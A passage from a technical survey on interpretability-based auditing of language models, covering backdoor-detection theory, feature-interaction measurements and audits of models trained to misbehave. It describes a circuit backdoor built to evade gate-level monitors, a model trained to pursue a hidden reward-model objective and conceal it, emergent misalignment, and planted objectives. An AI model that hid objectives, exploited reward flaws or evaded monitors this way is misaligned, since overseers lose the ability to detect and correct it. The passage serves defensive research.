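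These results don't show that circuits in trained networks are hard to find. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, NP-hardness means that no fast method works on every network, but trained networks may have regularities that make them much easier than the worst case. Satisfiability is also NP-hard, yet solvers routinely handle large industrial instances. The results are more discouraging for anyone who wants a guarantee, because a heuristic can miss a circuit that exists, and an attacker could deliberately build a hard case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) nevertheless addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

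### Several circuits for one behaviour

A reviewer who finds a circuit may have found only one of several. Suppose the coding assistant has a legitimate neuron $g$, which turns on "skip an input check" when earlier code has already checked the data, and the harmful neuron $h$, which turns it on for payment code with no named reviewer. On a payment prompt that names no reviewer and where the data have already been checked, both neurons fire, and either alone is enough to make the assistant leave out the check.

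The reviewer now looks for a small circuit that reproduces this output. The circuit through $g$ does so perfectly and has a true, innocent explanation, but its success gives no indication that $h$ exists. A better test is to ablate $g$ and see whether the check comes back. If it doesn't, something else must be causing the omission. Like the earlier removal tests, this one needs a prompt on which $h$ is active.

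One circuit can also have several readings. A reviewer could read the earlier formula $a+b-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ as an XOR gate or as binary addition, in which $a+b$ is the total, the ReLU is the carry and the output is the last binary digit. Both readings are correct when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. If $a$ has strength 2 and $b$ is absent, the output is 0, which fits the addition reading but not the XOR reading. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, the output is −1, which fits neither.

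Researchers generally look for explanations of a network's behaviour in one of two ways. Some first find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and look for a part of the network that matches it. Both methods can yield more than one explanation. In very small networks trained on logic gates, where every circuit can be enumerated, researchers have found many circuits that reproduce the same behaviour and many interpretations that fit a single circuit.

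An auditor who finds an innocent circuit that explains the behaviour on the tested prompts has therefore not ruled out a harmful one. The alternative circuits will often be harmless duplicates. To find out whether they are, the auditor has to think of a possible harmful explanation, then choose prompts on which it and the innocent explanation predict different outputs.

### Detecting a backdoor when it fires

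An auditor who cannot find a backdoor in advance might still catch it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$ from some class of functions $\mathcal F$ with outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
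3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either $f$ and a random input or $f^*$ and the trigger, and must tell which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and run it on other inputs, but never gets both $f$ and $f^*$ to compare. The trigger must be chosen at random, because attackers who could choose their own could make the two cases look identical.

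With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which measures how flexible it is. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

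where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Defence is therefore reliable when the backdoor affects a fraction of inputs much smaller than one over the VC dimension.

Rare triggers thus help the defender, who already has the suspicious input, although they make feature review harder. The defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's outputs, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the test more reliable. A more flexible class of functions needs a larger sample, which is more likely to include altered outputs.

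The general version of this defence takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence exists. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are planted backdoors that no efficient defender can detect, even with the trigger.

Some defences don't need learning. Christiano and colleagues give one for decision trees, which test one input bit after another until they reach a leaf containing the answer. The defender counts how many tests the suspicious input goes through. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million goes through 30 or more tests. If a backdoor changes only one input in 2⁶⁰, then on the trigger either the original tree or the backdoored one must use at least 30 tests. The trigger was random, so the original is very unlikely to use that many, and a long path is therefore a strong sign of a backdoor.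 They call this a *mechanistic* defence because it examines how the function computed its answer.

One might hope to do the same for logic gates by flagging any gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which is the closest result here to a harmful circuit made of benign parts. Take 21 input bits and let the original function be $x_{20}$ AND $x_{21}$. The backdoored version starts with $r_1=x_1$ and computes, for each $k$ from 2 to 20,

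$$r_k=\bigl(r_{k-1}\ \text{OR}\ (x_{21}\ \text{AND}\ x_k)\bigr)\ \text{AND}\ x_k,$$

with $r_{20}$ as the output. When $x_{21}$ is 1, each $r_k$ equals $x_k$, so the output is correct. When $x_{21}$ is 0, each step becomes $r_{k-1}$ AND $x_k$, and the output is 1 only if the first twenty bits are all 1. The two functions therefore differ on one input out of 2,097,152. Yet every gate receives each of its four possible input patterns on at least an eighth of random inputs. A monitor that watched the gates one at a time would see nothing odd when the trigger arrived.

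A monitor that checked combinations of values could catch this backdoor. On the trigger input, $x_{21}$ is 0 while $r_{19}$ is 1, which happens on only about one in a million random inputs. But these two values do not feed into the same gate, so the monitor would have to compare values from different parts of the circuit. Christiano and colleagues suggest first rewriting the formula as a simpler equivalent, in which one part computes the AND of the first twenty bits and is almost never on.

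They study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates in training and misbehaves when it detects that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because such a model's triggers need not be random. They also distrust defences based on learning a replacement, since a similar learning process might have produced the misbehaviour. A mechanistic defence might carry over better if it could detect the computation the model uses to tell that it is in training, but they have few examples of such defences. Unlike the defender in the game, real developers have the training data and a record of the training process, which might expose a trigger hidden in the finished network.

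## Measurements of how features combine in ordinary language models

The theorems show that a network can contain a great many gates, but not how many a trained model does contain or how much they affect its output. Researchers have started to measure this in openly available models that nobody trained to misbehave. On everyday prompts, and in the later layers, the combined effect of features is mostly the sum of their separate effects. The sum is less accurate in earlier layers, and much less accurate when researchers steer with many features at once.

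### Adding up the effects of sixteen features

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) directly test how features combine in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They take a prompt, choose one layer and one token, and find the 16 SAE features that activate most strongly there. They keep a random subset of the 16, subtract the contributions of the others, and run the rest of the model. They leave everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features reproduces the original model's behavior.

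For each subset $S$, they record one number, $g(S)$, that describes the model's behavior. In the subject-verb agreement task, $g(S)$ is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The other five tasks are copying a repeated name, choosing a pronoun to fit a biography, recalling a fact, comparing two numbers, and *indirect object identification*, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

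Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sample 384 of them for each prompt. They use 256 to fit a formula and the other 128 to test it. The simplest formula gives each feature one fixed effect:

$$g(S)\approx\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

A second formula adds a term for each of the 120 pairs, which applies when both features of the pair are present. The *SAE additivity residual*, or SAR₁, is the share of the variance in $g$ that the best formula of the simpler kind leaves unexplained:

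$$\mathrm{SAR}_1=\frac{\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(g(S)-\theta_0-\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i\big)^2\Big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(S)\big)},$$

where every subset is equally likely. A value of 0 means that the separate effects add up exactly, and 0.05 means that they account for 95% of the variance. SAR₂ is the share left over once the formula includes pairs.

Simple gates illustrate the SAR₁ scale. For an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both features are present, the best additive formula is $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12a+\tfrac12b$. It is off by ¼ on each of the four possible inputs, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The output's variance is 3/16, so SAR₁ is 1/3. This means that a behaviour consisting only of an AND gate still looks two-thirds additive. An OR gate also scores 1/3. For an XOR gate, no additive formula does better than a constant ½, so SAR₁ is 1.

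The fitted formula also has an advantage over a reviewer who tests features one at a time, because it draws on hundreds of combinations. When both inputs to an OR gate are present, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the reviewer predicts no change even when both are removed. That prediction has a mean squared error of 1/4, which is larger than the variance of the output. SAR₁ is thus the smallest error possible when adding up separate effects, and a reviewer's actual error may be several times larger.

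### Late and early layers

Ma and colleagues measured 57 combinations of model, layer and task, most of them in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The median residual across prompts was above zero in all 57. The median was zero to within rounding error in a control where the output was a linear function of the activation. At one fixed layer in each of the three main models, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through, the medians for the six tasks ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained between 92% and 98.5% of the variance on a typical prompt.

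The choice of late layers helps to explain these low figures, since few layers remain in which the features can interact. Ma and colleagues also compared an early layer with a late one for three of the tasks in each of the three models. The residual was higher at the early layer in eight of the nine comparisons. Some of their medians were:

| Model | Task | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
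| Gemma-3 4B | Recalling a fact | 0.172 | 0.076 |
| Mistral-7B | Recalling a fact | 0.266 | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Recalling a fact | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| Mistral-7B | Indirect object identification | 0.127 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Copying a name | 0.200 | 0.256 |

When Llama compared numbers, the median at layer 8 was 0.32, almost the value for a pure AND gate. A reviewer working on early features therefore has much less reason to trust the sum of their separate effects. The value does not show that the model uses an AND gate at that layer, because many mixtures of smaller interactions would give the same number.

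Ma and colleagues tested whether late features add up only because the last few layers are close to linear, in which case any set of directions would add up equally well. They replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, which span the same space and have the same total. The SAE's own features had the lower residual in all 18 combinations of model and task, though the gap was sometimes negligible. In Mistral, the median residuals for subject–verb agreement were 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the mixtures, while those for number comparisons were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

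SAE features are better units for predicting behaviour than arbitrary directions through the same activations, even though SAE training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, not features whose effects add up in later layers. This is encouraging for feature review. However, Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and found that how well an SAE reconstructed a prompt's activation was a poor guide to how well the separate effects of its features predicted the result of removing several together.

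### What pairs add

Adding pairs to the formula improved its predictions in every setting. When Ma and colleagues ranked the held-out subsets by predicted effect, the average correlation with the true ranking was 0.9782 using separate effects alone and 0.9959 with pairs added. Replacing the pairs with an equal number of randomly chosen triples gave worse predictions in all 18 settings, so the improvement did not come only from having more terms to fit.

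A correlation of 0.98 is high, but the predictions still include some errors that would matter to an auditor. Averaged over the 18 settings, the sum of separate effects got the direction of a change wrong for about 9% of the held-out subsets. For example, it predicted that removing certain features would raise the score of the correct answer when removing them actually lowered it. Including the effects of pairs reduced the error rate to about 5%. Most of these mistakes probably involve small changes, because ranking errors were tiny once Ma and colleagues weighted them by the size of the difference.

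Pairs of features explained 87% of the remainder for agreement in Mistral but only 28% for number comparisons in Gemma, so some behaviour depends on three or more features at once. These percentages are less reliable than the rankings, because the estimated residuals for a prompt typically varied by 14% to 18% with fresh random subsets, while the rank correlations varied by less than half a percent.

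### Steering with several features

Feature effects were far less additive when Ma and colleagues inserted features into a model. They took 16 steering directions that other researchers had published for Llama-3.1 8B, and applied each at its published strength and in its own layer. They tested 1,024 combinations, measuring the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

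Several things could explain the difference from the removal tests. The directions enter at different layers, so one can change how the model processes the next. They may also push the model into states it would not reach by itself. Accuracy can also change abruptly, because a shift in the scores affects it only when a different option comes first. The size of an intervention matters even without steering. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each removed contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. The results within single subjects were also uneven. Including pairs made the predictions worse for law, economics and mathematics, probably because 100 questions per subject are too few for a formula with 137 numbers.

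A reviewer who amplifies features one at a time and finds each one harmless has learned little about what happens when several are strong together. The model may or may not ever reach such a state without steering.

### What a low residual can hide

A residual of 2% could still contain a full-strength AND gate. Suppose that two of the 16 features feed an AND gate, and that each of the other 14 changes the output by as much as the gate does when both its inputs are on. The 14 features contribute a variance of 14 × 1/4 = 3.5. The gate contributes 3/16, of which only 1/16 is interaction. SAR₁ is then 0.0625 ÷ 3.6875, or about 0.017, near the bottom of the range that Ma and colleagues found in late layers. Such a gate would be easy to miss in the total, although the pair's own term in the second formula would reveal it.

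That calculation assumes that both inputs are active on the prompt. The removal test only removes active features, so a gate with an inactive input stays shut throughout and adds nothing to the residual. In the coding assistant described earlier, the harmful gate would have no effect on SAR₁ on a prompt that names a reviewer, however strong the gate is. If the gate opened on a few of the test prompts, the median over a thousand prompts would still barely change.

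Ma and colleagues also restrict their analysis to the 16 strongest features at one token and hold weaker features fixed, even though a weakly active feature can help open a gate. When they varied the number of features for number comparisons in Gemma-3 1B, the residual rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with twenty. This does not establish how large the residual would be for the hundreds of features active on a token in a larger model. All seven models they tested are small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters.

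So the measurements are evidence against the idea that interactions dominate everyday behaviour, and they give a reviewer some reason to trust the separate effects of features on common prompts. They provide almost no evidence about a harmful combination that occurs once in a billion tokens.

### Features that stay inactive until others are gone

Some features matter to a behaviour without being active while it happens. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the SAE features behind refusals of harmful requests in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Of the 110 features identified in Llama, 77 were inactive on prompts where they were supposed to matter, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. When only the active features were suppressed, the model often still refused, because the suppression switched on inactive features that then helped produce the refusal. In a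 follow-up test on Llama, 74% of the redundant features became active in this way.

A reviewer who checks the features active on a prompt would miss these backups. Their labels would not always help either, since about 31% of the backups in Llama were described as relating to punctuation or programming. In this case the backups protect a behaviour that developers want, but a harmful behaviour with similar backups could survive the removal of every feature that normally produces it.

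Prakash and colleagues also fitted two formulas to the features' activations, one linear and one with a term for every pair of features. The pairwise formula led them to features that affected refusal in many more cases, and they conclude that the features interact in a "fundamentally non-linear manner". But the comparison was uneven, because they used the pairwise formula to look for features related to ones they already knew were important, and did not use that knowledge with the linear formula. They also cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so another SAE might give a different list of backups.

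### Sorting connections into gates

Backups like these behave roughly as OR gates. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many of GPT-2 small's connections belong to OR gates, AND gates or what they call ADDER gates, where each input makes its own contribution. Their units were whole attention heads and MLPs, which are much coarser than SAE features.

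Chen and colleagues' method tells gates apart by comparing two patching searches that can miss different inputs. Corrupting parts of a normal run (*noising*) can miss inputs of an OR gate, restoring parts of a corrupted run (*denoising*) can miss inputs of an AND gate, and both find inputs of ADDER gates. The method therefore labels connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER.

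They checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same unit. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and clearly more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little. Both searches would find an XOR gate, so it would be labeled an ADDER, but removing both of its inputs would have no effect. XOR gates therefore cannot make up much of the ADDER group.

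How common each gate appeared depended on the search method. A greedy search, which checks connections one by one and keeps any whose removal has an effect above a set threshold, found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. Two other methods, which favour connections with large individual effects, found far fewer OR connections, and one of them also found few AND connections. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps, because an ADDER connection that one search narrowly excludes will look like part of an AND or OR gate. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by making the two searches return equal numbers of connections. Because the proportions vary with the search method, they can't be treated as a property of GPT-2, but every method found AND gates.

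ADDER gates contributed most to the output on all three tasks studied, which fits the low residuals that Ma and colleagues found in late layers. The difference between OR and AND gates is more interesting for a reviewer. In the circuit for indirect object identification, OR gates nearly always joined heads that did the same job, while AND gates joined heads that did different jobs. For instance, heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that carry information about the preceding word.

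The coding assistant's harmful gate also joins two unrelated functions. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such gates are normal in language models, so finding one would not in itself be a reason for suspicion. A reviewer would still have to work out what the gate does.

### A dictionary with entries for pairs

If pairs matter, a dictionary could include them. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, trained SAEs that reconstruct an activation from single features, pairs and triples:

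$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}f_if_j\,d_{ij}+\lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k}f_if_jf_k\,d_{ijk}.$$

As before, $f_i$ is the strength of a feature and $d_i$ is its direction. The new direction $d_{ij}$ contributes only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active, and the learned weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ scale the overall contributions of pairs and triples, respectively. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each, so PolySAE builds all the pair directions from a shared set of components, typically 64.

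One of PolySAE's pairs combines the features for "star" and "coffee" and is active on the word "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE must either give Starbucks its own feature or show two active features with no sign that they form a name. With PolySAE, a reviewer could see which features a combination came from.

The list of pairs was also fairly short. The 10,000 most active features in GPT-2 small form about 50 million pairs, but only 292,361 of them (0.6%) had a non-negligible pair term. Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how well 70,000 of these matched the concept that the two features would suggest together. About 12% scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reviewer could read a few hundred thousand pairs with automated help, but most of them would have no clear label.

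Koromilas and colleagues found that the strength of a pair term had almost no correlation with how often the two features were active together (0.06), whereas the covariance of features in an ordinary SAE had a correlation of 0.82 with that frequency. They take this as evidence that the pair terms capture how meanings combine. They may be right, which would help anyone looking for rare combinations. But because all pairs share the same components, even two features that never occur together receive some pair direction, and its size may be a by-product of fitting other pairs. Such accidental terms would also lower the correlation.

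There is weaker evidence that the pair terms describe something in the model and not just in the text. PolySAE had lower reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs in only three of twelve comparisons. Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards combined concepts. For example, steering with PolySAE's features for Canada and oil made it name the Keystone XL pipeline, while steering with an ordinary SAE's features made it name a different pipeline. But their steering vector was $d_i+d_j$, the sum of the two single-feature directions, so the experiment suggests that PolySAE learns better single features but does not test the pair directions.

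PolySAE's pair terms describe combinations that earlier layers have already written into the activation, whereas SAR₁ measures what later layers do with the features they receive. A gate that writes directly to an existing feature, like the one in the coding assistant, may not produce a pair term. A rare pair also contributes so little to the training error that PolySAE is unlikely to use its shared components to represent it.

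### Combinations that nobody expected to find

A discussion about XOR gave researchers an early hint that models represent many combinations of features. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had claimed that if a language model represents two features as directions, then one can usually read their XOR from its activations too, even where the model has no obvious use for it. Sam Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's claim (Marks 2024, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*).

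The experiments used *linear probes*, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations and compare it with a threshold. If a model has directions for $a$ and $b$, a probe can detect their AND with a high threshold or their OR with a low one. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the cases where exactly one is present (their XOR) from those where neither or both are. A linear probe can detect XOR only if the activations also vary along a third direction.

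Marks noticed a problem with taking this too far, which is that a model could not have a dedicated direction for every possible XOR. Among $N$ features there are about $2^N$ XORs of two or more, so twenty features already have over a million. Several replies to the post developed one possible explanation, that the XORs are represented by accident. One commenter suggested that some neurons respond to both $a$ and $b$. When $b$ is active, such a neuron is closer to its limit, so adding $a$ changes its output by less than usual. The model's representation of $a$ then depends slightly on $b$, and a probe can exploit the difference. The commenter expected models to be messy in this way because it lets them fit more computation into the same number of layers.

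Hänni and colleagues' theorem about layers with random weights supports the accidental explanation, because XOR equals $a+b-2ab$, where $ab$ is AND, and so becomes readable along with AND. The low residuals in late layers also support it, since they suggest that most of these readable combinations have little effect on the output.

Accidental combinations can still mislead a reviewer who relies on probes. Suppose a reviewer trains a probe for feature $a$ on texts in which $b$ never appears. In those texts, $a$ and "$a$ XOR $b$" always have the same value, so the probe may learn either one or a mixture. If it relies on the XOR, its answer will flip when $b$ appears. Marks saw this as a new reason to expect probes to fail on unfamiliar inputs, although the danger is smaller if activations vary much more along the directions for basic features than along those for XORs.

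### How much of a network one prediction needs

All these methods assume that a manageable part of the network accounts for what it does on a given prompt. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, tested this on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 short passages of English text. They worked backwards from the model's final output, repeatedly adding the connection that contributed most to a part they had already included. They then set all the other connections to zero and compared the resulting predictions with the full model's.

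About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the reduced network recovered 40% to 60% of the probability the full model spread over possible next tokens. Getting much closer to the full model took about ten times as many connections. Kervadec and colleagues describe a small core, mostly in the early layers, that makes a rough prediction, and a large, diffuse remainder that refines it.

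Even the core is large for a reviewer. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about 5 million connections on a 100-token prompt, so a core of 0.1% has about 5,000. The core also explains only the most likely token, while language models usually sample from several. A harmful token with a probability of 2% will appear in about one in fifty samples, and an explanation of the most likely token may leave out everything that produces the harmful one.

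The amount of computation also varied with the prompt. Models needed more of the network when their next-token predictions were less certain, although the correlation was weak, averaging 0.22. They needed less when the most likely token was a common word. Small circuits may therefore best explain the most routine predictions.

These figures come from one method of choosing connections, and a better method might recover the same predictions with fewer. Kervadec and colleagues rank connections by the size of the vector they carry, because testing millions of connections individually would take too much computing power. They acknowledge that size doesn't guarantee causal importance, and that setting connections to zero can put a model into unnatural states. Ranking by size could also miss a gate that writes a small vector that a later layer amplifies into a large effect.

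## Feature-level audits of models trained to misbehave

The best evidence that feature review can work comes from models that researchers train to misbehave, called *model organisms* after the lab animals used in biology. Because the researchers know what behaviour they planted, they can check whether an auditor finds it. In several of these tests, auditors have used SAE features to find the planted behaviour.

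### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

The best-known test is an auditing game from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). A "red team" invented 52 flaws in reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 flaws as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the claim that reward models score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. At first the model readily admitted this, so the red team also trained it to keep the objective secret.

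Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model, with varying access to it and to a sample of its training data. After the teams had done some open-ended investigation, Anthropic told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

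A single researcher on the fastest team finished in 90 minutes. The team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until it found one that fires on training documents about reward-model flaws, and those documents contained the answer. The SAE in effect served as an index to the training data. Anthropic later found that a plain semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, retrieved such documents equally well from the same prompt.

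The teams also found many of the model's odd habits just by chatting with it. When they started its answer with the opening of a "hidden scratchpad", its continuation sometimes showed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. Only one team worked without the data, so it is hard to say whether such clues could have been enough, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

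The SAE did better than semantic search when starting from the chocolate omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text only turns up more recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, features for reward-model flaws are active along with the features for cooking. Anthropic switched the reward-model-flaw features on and off and showed that they cause the model to add chocolate. This is strong evidence for feature review, since an auditor could start from one strange answer and find its hidden cause.

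Even so, the label alone would not have been enough to show that the model was misaligned, because a model could have such a feature just from training on text about flawed reward models. The feature was suspicious because it was active during a recipe, and the auditor needed the strange recipe to see this.

The design of the test also made it likely that the model would have a feature that could be named. The red team taught the flaws through documents that described them in words, and the model could extend its habit to flaws it had not practised only by using what those documents had in common. If it had instead learned 52 unrelated habits through rewards, there would have been less reason to expect a single feature behind them.

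### Features that change during training

An auditor who has copies of a model from before and after a round of training can look for features that became more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to investigate *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes malicious in general. For instance, after training on insecure code or bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o may suggest robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

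Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training.
2. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
3. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, and keep those that produce the most misaligned answers while at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
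4. Label the ten strongest by looking at the texts that activate them.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and ranked tenth by rise in activation. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the misaligned models. The rise in this feature's activation was also enough to separate every misaligned model from every aligned one in the fine-tuning domains that Wang and colleagues examined.

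The feature's activation sometimes rose before behavioural tests detected misalignment. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The activation also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored 0% for misalignment but had become more deceptive on other evaluations.

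GPT-4o already had the harmful-sounding "toxic persona" feature before it was trained to misbehave. The change in the feature's activation revealed the training.

Some of the other nine features had much blander labels, including "understatement", "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", the last described only as English reflective prose and dialogue. Someone reading through 2.1 million labels would have had little reason to investigate any of these. Yet all three could make GPT-4o misaligned when amplified, and steering against them reduced misalignment in the models trained to misbehave. The understatement feature was particularly active after training on subtly wrong advice.

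The labels may be poor. The output tokens most aligned with the "first person narrative" feature include "relish", "joy" and a fragment of "perverse", so a better label might mention narrators who enjoy something they shouldn't. In any case, these features would have failed a review that included amplifying them, at least if the reviewer used questions like the 44 in the test. So they are not evidence that a feature can pass every test and still contribute to harm.

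The models trained to misbehave each had a different mixture of misbehaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas amplifying the feature for sarcasm and satire could make it give wrong answers. Wang and colleagues write that explaining how the features work together may require circuit analysis, and other researchers have since applied attribution methods to misaligned completions.

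Researchers also disagree about whether a shift towards a bad persona is the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training may also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, part of the problem is a loss of structure across many features, which a search for features that became more active could easily miss.

Ranking features by change also has a practical difficulty, because training on medical advice will raise medical features whether or not the advice is good. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by comparing the misaligned model with one trained on harmless examples from the same field, so that shifts caused by the field cancel out. It then takes the 200 features that rose most in each field and selects among them by hand, using their explanations. The selection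 therefore depends on the labels again, and features like "understatement" will drop out if the person selecting prefers explanations that sound sinister.

Wang and colleagues list several reasons why their audit was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, and a grading model could detect it reliably on a ready-made set of questions. The training was brief and narrow, so the harmful change was probably among the largest in the model. When they repeated the ranking without the 44 questions, using only the texts from the bad training, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they do not know how well the later step of testing which features cause misbehaviour would work for an auditor who did not know what misbehaviour to look for.

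### Features that other models lack

An auditor who does not have the earlier version of a model can compare the model with others instead. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four open models at once. They then fit a linear map that predicts the audited model's activations on a text from the features active in the other four. They train a second, smaller dictionary on the part of the activations that the map fails to predict.

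They tested this on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving each model out of the reference group when auditing it. In both, they planted three objectives by adding small sets of extra weights: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and praising the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked the features in the second dictionary by how much more active they were in answers that showed the planted objective than in control answers. A feature for the objective ranked first in every run. For the Mistral models, the best such feature ranked twelfth on average in an ordinary SAE trained on those models, and ninth in a crosscoder trained on each Mistral model together with Llama.

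The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. The ordinary SAE and the crosscoder were each trained on 400 million tokens, while the second dictionary was trained on only 360 transcripts. In the one case with a published breakdown, 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions came from answers to prompts that elicit the planted objective. With so much of its training text about mousse, the dictionary was likely to have a prominent feature for it.

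Wu and Che then suppressed the planted behaviour by adjusting the model's activations along six of these feature directions as it wrote. Averaged over the objectives and both models, the share of answers showing the behaviour fell from 1.000 to 0.588 at a strength of 14, to 0.050 at 15 and to 0.000 at 16. The six directions together can therefore control the behaviour, but the experiment does not show that any one of them can do so alone, which a reviewer testing features singly would need to know. The control answers stayed at zero throughout, but they had contained none of the planted content before the suppression, so they provide little evidence about side effects. Wu and Che acknowledge that the suppression can make answers generic.

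The feature labels did not need to sound harmful. One of the decisive features fired on innocuous phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". It stood out because Wu and Che sorted the features using transcripts of an objective they already knew about.

The method could help with harmful combinations of ordinary features because its prediction depends on which features are active in the *other* models as they process the same text. Suppose the coding assistant described earlier is about to omit a needed input check. Its "skip an input check" feature will be active, while the corresponding activity in the reference models will probably be weak. The difference would end up in the second dictionary, even though the feature is familiar. An auditor would still need a prompt that opens the harmful gate, and would have to realise that a harmless-sounding feature was active in the wrong place. If every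 reference model had the same gate, the difference would disappear. Wu and Che note the general limitation that whatever all the reference models share looks normal.

When applied to Qwen with nothing planted, the method also found features for media suspensions and emergency powers that the reference models did not account for. Suppressing these features lowered Qwen's refusal rate on certain political questions from 100% to 64%. This result is a lead rather than a measured success because there was no known answer to check it against.

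### SAEs against other auditing tools

An audit that succeeds with SAEs does not show that the auditor needed them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russian geopolitical interests and inventing citations. They trained the models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two further methods to train them not to confess.

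The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour. With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. With the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue, 58.0% did. This tool needed no access to the audited model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four groups of models.

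SAEs did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws, and in one version the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. These topics are harmless, but the agent could use them to choose its questions, and the model's answers then revealed its bias. Two prompt-only tools did better, with 15 successes each.

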